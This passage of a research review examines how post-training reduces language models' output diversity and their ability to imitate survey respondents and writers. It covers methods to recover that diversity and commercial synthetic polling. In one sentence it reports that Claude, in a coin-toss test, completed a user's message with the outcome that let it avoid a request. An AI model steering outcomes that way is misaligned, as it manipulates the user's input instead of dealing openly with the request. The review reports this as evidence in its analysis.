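Raising the temperature makes less likely answers more common, but it may not be enough to correct a gap as large as GPT-4o's. On the 70/30 target, the log-probabilities of A and B differed by over 14 nats, which made A more than 1.2 million (e¹⁴) times as probable as B.

Sampling at temperature T divides the 14-nat gap between the log-probabilities of A and B by T. A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 nats, and so a temperature of 14/0.85, or about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which leaves a gap of 7 nats, so B appears about once in 1,100 calls.

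A temperature of 17 would also make unrelated words far more likely. Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 other tokens, each with a log-probability 40 nats below A's. At a temperature of 1, they almost never appear. At 17, each is about a tenth as likely as A, and together they are almost 3,000 times as likely, so the model would produce nonsense.

Software could prevent this by allowing only the listed options, but the right temperature also differs between questions. One of the five-option targets needed a temperature of at least 56. To choose the right temperature, a pollster would already have to know the true distribution.

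### Describing without sampling

GPT-4o could describe distributions it failed to sample from. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 answers in a single call, or for the percentages, the average distance from the five target distributions was only 0.03. When they asked for one answer per call, the average was at least 0.43 with each of eight prompts.

One of those eight prompts told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching option. For the 70/30 split, a number below 0.7 meant A. GPT-4o followed the procedure but picked only numbers between 0.23 and 0.65, so its answer was always A.

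The lists of 20 aren't random draws either. The items came in nearly the same order in all ten lists, and for a fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. A list lets the model work out how many of each answer to include, and the failure returned when the list had only one item. The base version of Llama could also write reasonably accurate lists, so this ability doesn't come from post-training.

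The same split appears with real opinions. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The total variation distance between its answers and the survey results averaged 0.46. The distance was 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o directly for the distribution of answers. Matching the descriptions to the people who had answered each question did not help (0.48).

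They also ran each of 100 person-question pairs 50 times. For 57 of the pairs, the answer was the same every time. Real people who share those six traits would not all agree, so the answers should vary somewhat.

A lack of knowledge explains little of this error. On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were worst, they were closer to the survey than the simulated respondents were (0.34 against 0.49). The results agree with those of Grief-Albert and colleagues, whose assistants were better at estimation than at emulation. But Jang and colleagues didn't test base models on the survey questions, so their results don't show how much of the assistant's 0.46 error in simulating respondents came from post-training.

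### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of each. All the models received the same brief instructions, apart from formatting.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favored 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but only by a small margin. By a standard measure of divergence, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even distribution as the base models. The 70-billion-parameter models were less random than the smaller ones.

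West and Potts then asked the models for sequences of ten such numbers. A random sequence usually contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, while every post-trained model's most often had none. Three of the four large post-trained models used the eleven numbers more evenly overall than the base model, because they avoided repeats.

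In two games, the models played against a program that could read their probabilities and choose the best reply to their most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. In hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched one.

| | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
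| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Meta's own post-trained version | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

These tests measure unpredictability, not resemblance to people. West and Potts note that people also favour 7 and avoid repeats when they try to be random. A perfect imitation of a person choosing a number would therefore fail the randomness test too, though its choices would vary with the person it imitated.

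The poetry test is closer to a test of imitation. Paid crowdworkers compared four-line poems by the large base model and two of its post-trained versions. They picked a poem by the base model as the most original on all four topics, but never as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The study is small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests how training on people's preferences could remove unusual writing.

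Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured this trade-off between diversity and quality. They sampled ten replies to each of several open-ended chat requests from Llama 3 8B and its post-trained version, and grouped replies that were equivalent in meaning. The base model's replies were more diverse, falling into 8.13 groups on average, compared with 2.58 for the post-trained model. A reward model scored the post-trained replies higher for quality, at 7.62 compared with 1.28.

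The quality figure needs careful interpretation because reward models learn what raters like in an assistant's replies, and post-training aims at much the same thing. A bored one-line answer would score badly as help for a user, even though a real forum member might write exactly that.

### How rewards sharpen a distribution

These experiments establish that post-training narrows a model's output, but researchers disagree about why. One explanation starts from the goal of reinforcement learning. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

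maximise E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities for complete replies y, π gives the new model's, R(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π by setting the derivative with respect to each reply's probability to zero:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

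The ideal result is the starting distribution reweighted by reward. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and one scores 1 point higher. If the penalty weight β is 1, the better reply becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. If β is 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely. When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can remove almost all variety.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under such a penalty, every reply with some probability in the starting model keeps some after training. But that probability can be too small to be useful to a pollster, as when a minority opinion now turns up only once in 22,000 interviews.

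According to the formula, two replies with equal rewards should keep their original proportions, but real training may not preserve them. A model that always gives one of the replies earns as much reward as a model that gives both, so the reward does not bring back a reply that has become rare by accident. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly, in which case training with a small β favours a narrow model that reliably earns the reward over a varied one that sometimes misses it.

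### Raters who prefer typical text

The reward itself may favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text. They model the reward as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α · ln π₀(y)

where R_true is how good the reply really is and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term.) Substituting this into the formula for the best model gives

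π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good replies, this works like lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose a base model describes the weather as "nice" in 60% of its answers and "bad" in 40%. If γ is 5, the shares become 88% and 12%, even though raters don't prefer either answer.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings of both the correctness and the overall helpfulness of replies. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies matched on prompt and correctness rating. Replies to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

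Equally correct replies can differ in clarity and completeness. A muddled reply is both improbable and unhelpful, so some of this apparent bias may be sound judgement. West and Potts's poetry results fit the theory better, since people recognised the base model's poems as the most original but tended to prefer others.

Sharpening can also make long texts unlike anything a person would write. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. Similarly, a model that always chose the most likely continuation of a blogger's post could leave out every joke, if at each point a joke was less likely than a plain sentence.

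### Training examples with one voice

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training, so the fine-tuned model should reproduce whatever variety the fine-tuning examples contain. If one or two other models wrote most of those examples, the fine-tuned model learns to write like them.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks diversity through three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models that share a base model. The Think line was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct line continued from the fine-tuned Think model, with examples from a broader range of sources. The third line went straight to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The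 table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the Think model had lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Further supervised fine-tuning on the broader Instruct examples reduced the loss to 38%, so the effect on diversity depended on the examples used. The losses were especially large on a set of conversations about contested values, where the finished Think model lost 78%.

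Post-training data can give a model very specific habits. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The same review cites a study by Liu that found the opposite, that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO removed it. The Olmo 3 results suggest that both patterns can occur, depending on the training examples.

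Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give a theoretical reason why fine-tuning itself doesn't cause the loss of variety. They measure collision, the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If answers split 60/40 between two options, the collision probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model always gives the same answer, it is 1. They prove that a model's collision probability can differ from that of the target population by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. Training that brings a model close enough to the distribution of human answers must therefore give it nearly human variety. Ordinary post-training has a different target, because its examples show how an assistant should reply.

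### The assistant between the model and the person

Another possible explanation is that the other personas survive post-training, but the assistant persona interferes with them. A model asked to answer as a retired miner would then answer as an assistant imagines a retired miner would. This follows naturally from the persona selection model, in which post-training gives the assistant much more weight than other personas.

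In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this persona inside three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each role and in its normal behaviour as an assistant. The difference between the assistant's average and the average over the roles is a direction in the network's activity, which they call the Assistant Axis.

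They then pushed the models' activity along this direction while they answered, without changing any parameters. Normally, when Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. In 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and researcher, all three models became more likely to take on a different identity.

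However, pushing a model too far toward the opposite end of the axis can replace one artificial voice with another instead of producing a realistic person. When Lu and colleagues pushed further, the models often wrote in a mystical or theatrical style. Qwen usually invented a human life for itself, while Gemma tended to adopt non-human characters.

Ordinary conversation can move a model along the axis too. Requests for practical instructions kept the models close to the assistant persona, while requests to write in a particular voice moved them away. The researchers conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to that persona. But their tests recorded whether a model claimed to be somebody else, and a model that says it was born in São Paulo may still have an assistant's opinions and prose.

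### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different things about when variety disappears and what remains.

| Explanation | Stage where the loss occurs | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer typical text | Stages that use human ratings | The base model's likeliest answers, more often |
| Rewards sharpen the distribution | Preference training and reinforcement learning | The best-rewarded answers |
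| Examples teach one voice | Supervised fine-tuning | Text about as varied as the examples |
| The assistant persona intervenes | Any stage that strengthens the assistant | Text with the assistant's views and habits, however varied |

No single explanation fits all the results. Human ratings can't be the only cause. According to its developer's public description, the post-trained Mistral model had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet it did much worse than its base version. (Raters' tastes could still have influenced it indirectly, if assistants trained on ratings wrote some of its training examples.) Reinforcement learning also doesn't always cause a large loss of diversity. The Olmo 3 models that had only reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity, even though their training included no penalty for moving away from the base model. Their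 rewards mostly came from automatic checks, which may accept many different texts, so this result is weaker evidence about rewards based on human taste.

A persona bottleneck is harder to separate from plain loss of entropy, where the model has the right distribution but in a sharpened form, because much of the evidence fits both. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's answer moved to B when B became the more likely option, as it would from sharpening alone. The contrast between describing a distribution and sampling from it also fits both explanations. A sharpened model can still write "70%" if that is its most likely answer, and an assistant can report on a group without speaking as one of its members.

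A persona isn't needed to explain even the exaggerated differences between groups that Grief-Albert and colleagues found in post-trained models. If 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes, setting γ = 5 changes those figures to about 88% and 12%, which widens the gap from 20 points to about 77.

Some results suggest that post-training does more than sharpen the model's distribution. West and Potts report that post-trained models still preferred certain numbers after temperature was used to account for differences in entropy. Sharpening alone should have disappeared with that adjustment. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety in wording stayed the same or rose while variety in meaning fell. On story prompts, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If the model had only become more predictable word by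 word, both scores should have fallen. But base models often repeat themselves, which lowers their wording score. Examples written by two models could also teach a narrow range of ideas in varied language.

The clearest sign of a persona is the coin toss described by Marks and colleagues, in which Claude completed a user's message with the outcome that let it avoid a harmful request. Sharpening alone wouldn't explain this preference, because both outcomes were equally likely to begin with. The steering experiments also support the persona account. Steering along one direction made other identities more accessible without changing the models' parameters, which would have been impossible if post-training had erased those identities.

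Neither experiment measured how well a model imitates real people. A direct test would push a post-trained model away from the assistant persona by different amounts while it answers survey questions or continues a writer's posts. At each step, researchers would adjust the temperature until the model's responses were as varied as the base model's, then compare them with people's real responses. If the errors fell as the model moved away from the persona, the persona would be causing some of them. If matching the variety removed the errors without any push, sharpening would be enough to explain them.

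## Ways to recover imitation in post-trained models

Developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so many people who want to simulate a population or a writer have only an assistant. They can change the prompt and, if the model is open-weight, they can also change the sampling method or train the model further.

### Asking for the percentages

The simplest method is to ask the model for the distribution of a group's answers instead of simulating its members. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three ways of getting a group's opinions from an assistant: reading the probabilities of the option letters, asking for a list of 30 answers in one reply, and asking for a percentage for each option. The questions came from US and international opinion surveys, and from a new survey in which 346 people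 rated how likely they were to read acclaimed books. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers.

| | Letter probabilities | List of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

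The letter probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same share, which has an error of 0.363. Adjusting their temperature halved GPT-4's error, to 0.273, but barely reduced Llama 3 70B's, to 0.469.

Stated percentages did best with every model, though the comparison is slightly unfair to lists because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. The averages also include prompts that supplied real results for five similar questions, which a pollster working on a new topic may not have.

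This method needs one model call per question and group instead of one per respondent. It recovers only the aggregate, because it doesn't link opinions to individual respondents.

### Turning percentages into respondents

Software can turn the percentages back into individuals. Meister and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote but didn't test it.

Suppose a pollster wants 1,000 simulated residents with opinions on the bypass. The pollster asks the model once how residents would answer, and it gives 45% in favour, 15% undecided and 40% against. For each resident, ordinary software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.45 means in favour, one from 0.45 to 0.60 means undecided, and anything higher means against. The pollster then opens a new conversation for each resident, puts the assigned answer in the prompt, and asks the model to explain it as that person would.

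The software has to draw the numbers, because an assistant's own "random" numbers fall in too narrow a range.

If the poll has a second question, the pollster has to ask for its percentages separately for each answer to the first, to preserve any link between the two. Suppose 80% of the bypass's opponents want more buses, but only 50% of other residents do. Then 62% of all residents want more buses, and 32% want more buses and oppose the bypass. If the software draws the two answers independently, only about 25% of the simulated residents will hold both views.

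By the tenth three-option question, there are 19,683 possible sets of earlier answers. The pollster needs percentages only for the sets that occur, at most 1,000 here, but the model also has to predict which opinions go together. The assistants Ma and colleagues tested on musical taste mostly failed to do this. The explanations will also still be in the assistant's prose.

### Several answers at once

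Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several complete answers in one reply, using an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". They reason that a sharpened model gives the most likely reply to any request. It therefore repeats one particular joke when asked for a joke about coffee, but the most likely set of five jokes contains different ones.

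When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95 times and gave only two different states. With Verbalized Sampling, it answered California five times and gave 20 different states. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from an ordinary request. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it also recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

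Much of this benefit comes from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. Human raters scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, and the averages were 1.83 for ordinary requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers.

The probabilities seem to matter more in a test closer to silicon sampling. In an earlier experiment with people, one participant tried to persuade another to give some of their pay to a charity. Zhang and colleagues had nine models play the person being persuaded. At each turn, the model wrote several candidate replies, and software picked one at random. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance in the table is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, where 0 means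 they match.

| | Ordinary request | List | Verbalized Sampling | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.390 | 0.287 | 0.198 | 0.119 | – |
| Average error per participant | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.625 | 0.608 | – |
| Distinct words, as a share of all words | 0.178 | 0.234 | 0.269 | 0.400 | 0.419 |
| School grade level of the language | 5.09 | 5.40 | 5.22 | 3.50 | 3.59 |

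Verbalized Sampling halved the error in the distribution of donations but hardly improved the predictions for individual participants, which even a perfect imitator would often get wrong. It failed more clearly on language, which became more varied but stayed well above the human grade level. A small model fine-tuned on the real conversations came close to that level. The method therefore makes individual answers vary more realistically, but they are still in the assistant's style.

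This method requires generating several replies for each one used, and quality falls as the number of candidates rises. Stronger models gain more from it. It had almost no effect on how often models refused harmful requests.

Users can also ask for only answers below a stated probability, which increases variety further. This may help a novelist looking for ideas, but it would ruin a poll because it over-represents rare opinions.

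### Changing the wording or the format

Some applications need a separate call for each simulated person. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description between calls. This lowered GPT-4o's survey error by about a fifth at no extra cost, although asking for the percentages still did much better. Some of the added variation was realistic rather than random noise, because the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans moved closer to the real differences, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68.

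Another approach is to make the prompt look like a document instead of a request. "Write a forum post as a retired miner" is a task for an assistant, so the prompt could instead contain a forum header, two earlier posts and a username. These suggest that a forum member will write the next text, which could make the model more likely to adopt a persona other than the assistant.

There is little evidence that changing the prompt format recovers imitation in post-trained models. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models with a plain template, headed "Description", "Input" and "Output", and two chat-style prompts, and kept each model's best result. The tasks included predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. The post-trained models were still significantly less accurate than their base versions in 35 of 76 comparisons, and more accurate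 in only seven.

Two results described earlier are slightly more encouraging. Worked examples somewhat reduced the post-trained Qwen2.5 model's sampling error, and the opening words of a real blog post made assistants' continuations harder for GPTZero to detect. None of these tests used a realistic web page as the prompt, so they may understate how well the method works.

### Two models writing one text

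Somebody with both versions of a model can combine them while they generate text. Wang and colleagues, who measured the trade-off between diversity and quality in Llama 3 8B, call their method Base-Aligned Model Collaboration, or BACo. Neither model needs further training. At each step, a simple rule decides which of them supplies the next token:

next token from the base model if max p_base(token) < γ, otherwise from the post-trained model

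A low maximum means that the base model spreads its probability over many continuations. If the threshold γ is 0.3, the base model's most likely word after "The new bypass is" might have a probability of 0.12, so the base model generates the next word. After "as a matter of", it might give "fact" a probability of 0.9, so the post-trained model generates the next word. With a higher γ, the base model generates more of the text.

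The most successful version adds an overriding rule that the post-trained model writes the next token if its most likely choice is punctuation or formatting. The software switches models only between words, since the two models might split a word into different tokens.

Wang and colleagues plotted diversity against quality at different settings and measured the area under each method's curve. BACo averaged 0.40, compared with 0.26 for the best alternative. On one set of open-ended prompts, four expert judges found BACo's outputs more diverse than the post-trained model's 79% of the time and rated their quality 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83. On ordinary chat requests, the advantages were smaller, with BACo's outputs rated more diverse 64% of the time and scoring 3.83 for quality, compared with 3.44.

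The variety evidently came from the base model. Combining two post-trained models under the same rule gave an area of 0.01 on one benchmark, compared with 0.47 for BACo.

BACo produces individual texts, but the study didn't compare them with what any group of people would write. The punctuation rule may harm imitation, because a forum member's missing commas and odd line breaks are part of their style, and the rule leaves punctuation and line breaks to the assistant. The base model also contributes less as a text goes on, so a long post could drift back towards the assistant's voice. If a user sets γ too high, the text tends to end early.

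The method also requires access to both models, so it doesn't work with a closed assistant. Anyone who can use it could also use the base model alone, but the assistant is worth including because it follows instructions more reliably.

### Fine-tuning on survey results

Further training can target the proportions directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, fine-tuned models on 3,229 Pew questions, each paired with the answers of 22 groups, such as people living in the southern United States. The loss for each question and group is the KL divergence between the group's answers and the model's probabilities for the option letters, so a model does poorly if it always gives the most common answer.

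The researchers tested the models on about 500 Pew questions on topics that were not in the training data. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the human answers. A uniform guess would score 0.178, and a second sample of people would score 0.031.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
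| After fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

The errors fell by roughly a third to two-fifths, and by similar amounts on questions from another organisation's survey. They also fell for groups absent from the training data, such as people under 30.

Before training on survey data, Llama 2 7B could barely use the group labels. Its predictions for people with one level of education were about as close to the real answers of people at every other level as to those of the intended group. After training on survey data from only two of the six levels, its predictions for all six followed the human pattern. Suh and colleagues suggest that survey data help because ordinary text rarely links a person's identity to their opinion so explicitly.

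The main cost is collecting the data. A random quarter of the dataset gave about three-quarters of the improvement. The researchers estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times the full dataset to reach a distance of 0.07, which is still more than twice the error of a second human sample.

All four models in the main test were base models, so the results don't show that this training restores imitation in a post-trained assistant. The method also predicts only the distribution of a group's answers to one question at a time. Software can draw individual answers from that distribution, but the training doesn't teach the model which answers come from the same person.

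### Fine-tuning on many kinds of variation

Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many kinds of variation. Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks with no single right answer, including survey responses, poems in a given form and random draws from probability distributions. Many training sequences contain several answers by the same person.

Each sequence usually opens with a description of the task, followed by examples in random order. The loss counts only the outputs, such as a person's answers, and not the questions. When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description to go on, so it does best by matching the distribution of answers in the population. With each further answer, it can narrow its predictions to that person. Training thus gives the model thousands of short examples of the updating that the mixture formula describes.

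The table gives averages over three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks from data sources not used in training. The losses are relative to those of the standard method, which starts from the base model. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum Tuning from base | Spectrum Tuning from post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
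| Loss on multiple-choice answers | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Loss on free text | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Different valid outputs in 100 attempts, from a description alone | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |

The main practical gain, shown in the last row, is that the tuned models could work from a description and still vary their answers. A base model usually needs examples before it produces valid outputs, and a post-trained model repeats itself.

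In a test on individual respondents to the World Values Survey, Gemma 3 12B predicted a person's next answer correctly 43% of the time after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 42% for the base model and 40% for the post-trained one. Their losses differed much more. Converted to probabilities, the losses show that the Spectrum-tuned model typically gave the person's real answer a probability of 26%, the base model 22%, and the post-trained model under 2%. Post-training made the model's best guess only slightly less accurate, but it left hardly any probability for people who answered differently.

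The standard method trained for one pass over 38,800 sequences. It produces individual outputs as well as better distributions, but on free text it mostly only matched the base model. The tuned models also perform like base models on general tests, so they score lower than ordinary assistants.

### Fine-tuning on what users write

A third kind of training data is the human side of conversations with assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's messages. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted. The models then learned to produce the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation when the user had.

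The resulting model, UserLM-8b, started from the base version of Llama 3 8B. The table compares it with GPT-4o, which was given detailed instructions to write like a user and make occasional typos.

| | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's average confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Lexical diversity of opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Word overlap with the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
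| Stays in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |

For the last row, the simulated user asked a quiz question and the assistant replied that it didn't know. GPT-4o usually went back to the assistant role and answered the question.

A stronger assistant isn't automatically a better imitator. As a simulated user, GPT-4o mini stayed in role 80% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o, and Llama 3 8B beat its 1-billion-parameter relative on only one of six measures. Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users, but this is less certain, because the pattern rests on only two pairs of models and GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini on two measures.

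The simulated users also asked GPT-4o for help with programming and mathematics problems. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of the problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The lower score may be a more realistic estimate of how well GPT-4o helps real people. However, UserLM-8b also left out more of the necessary information, and the experiment had no real users for comparison.

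Training took 227 hours on four graphics processors. The model writes individual messages, but it imitates ChatGPT users in general. Imitating one person would also require fine-tuning it on that person's writing.

Without further training, a base model isn't a good substitute here. The base version of Llama 3 8B predicted real users' messages worse than the post-trained version did, with a perplexity of 48 compared with 21 when both had the summary. The post-trained version may have done better because post-training had taught it the format of such conversations.

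### Hidden or damaged

Researchers disagree about whether post-training hides the ability to imitate or damages it. The right prompt can recover a hidden ability, even from a closed assistant, but recovering a damaged one requires access to the base version or the means to retrain the model.

Zhang and colleagues argue that post-trained models keep much of their original diversity and that prompting can recover it. Jang and colleagues agree that the knowledge survives post-training, but they expect a lasting fix to require a different training objective, because no prompt they tried made GPT-4o's answers occur in the right proportions when it gave one answer at a time.

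The accuracy of the stated percentages is good evidence that knowledge about opinions survives post-training, since a model couldn't give accurate percentages without it. The recovered diversity is weaker evidence, because a list of five different answers may vary in ways the base model's answers would not, and the donation experiment suggests that the assistant's style remains.

Spectrum Tuning worked almost as well when it started from post-trained models as from base models. This suggests that post-training leaves much of the ability to imitate intact, although the method's 38,800 training sequences may have retaught some of it. Researchers could test these explanations by retraining an assistant on some writers and then asking it to imitate others who appeared only in the pre-training data.

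The best evidence that post-training damages imitation comes from user simulation. Naous and colleagues got worse results when they started the same training from post-trained models instead of base models. The larger post-trained model even ended up with a higher perplexity (27) than the smaller one (18). Longer training might have closed the gap.

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider opinions and prose separately. Spectrum Tuning succeeded mostly on choices among options and short outputs, while user simulation depends on exact wording. After Spectrum Tuning, the post-trained starting point still had a 5% higher loss on free text. Some of the written opinions in its tests have a loss of about 165 nats, so a 5% increase would add about 8 nats and make the person's real words about 3,000 times less probable. An assistant may therefore still be able to predict what people think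 after partly losing the ability to write as they do.

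## Synthetic polls and imitated voices in real use

Companies already sell simulated opinions to businesses and political campaigns, and people have used language models to write as members of a forum or under someone else's name. Most of these systems run on post-trained models, so their failures don't show what base models can do.

### Simulated customers and voters

Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells surveys of "agentic twins", simulated stand-ins for real consumers. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, based on its own figures.

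Simile grew out of academic work that included *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put each transcript in a model's prompt. The simulated people matched the real ones on about 69% of the questions in a social survey. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers. The study's headline accuracy of 85% is 69 divided by 81, so a buyer who read it as the share of correct answers would overestimate the simulations.

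In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. The finding came from a simulation by Aaru, a New York start-up, but the story didn't mention this at first. Axios later added an editor's note and a clarification, according to Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht's essay in The Straits Times, *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*.

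The numbers appear to come from Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which puts trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%. It describes Aaru's data as exceptionally accurate and its approach as free of bias and respondent fatigue. But a majority this small would be uncertain even in a real poll, since a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Simulating thousands more people reduces the error due to chance, but not any error in the model's estimate of how much people trust nurses.

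Weatherby and Recht also object on principle, because a poll is supposed to record what people think now and a simulation only predicts it. They point out that Aaru's simulation of the 2024 US presidential election predicted a narrow win for Kamala Harris. That is weak evidence against the method, because real polls also showed a close race.

Readers usually can't tell where a published percentage came from. In August 2026, a polling firm admitted to faking survey results in two prominent races and called it a social experiment, as Rothschild reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026).

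### Pew's digital twins

On 30 September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a large independent test of digital twins, which are simulated copies of individual real people. It built one for each respondent. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how the twins retook three surveys from January, March and April 2026, which had 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 respondents respectively.

The twins' profiles were much more detailed than the lists of eight or fourteen traits in the academic studies. They included each person's party, ideology, religious attendance and 2024 vote, along with 71 other items from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1 wrote "expert reflections" on what the answers in each profile might imply about the person. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered one question at a time, with the twin's earlier answers in the prompt.

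The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, Smith reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). The gap was more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. The table shows some of the larger errors, from Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026).

| | Real respondents | Twins |
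|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| China has been getting stronger | 62% | 100% |
| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| Canada has been getting weaker | 23% | 77% |
| Have trouble falling asleep on some days | 36% | 77% |
| Have visited ten or more other countries | 13% | 1% |

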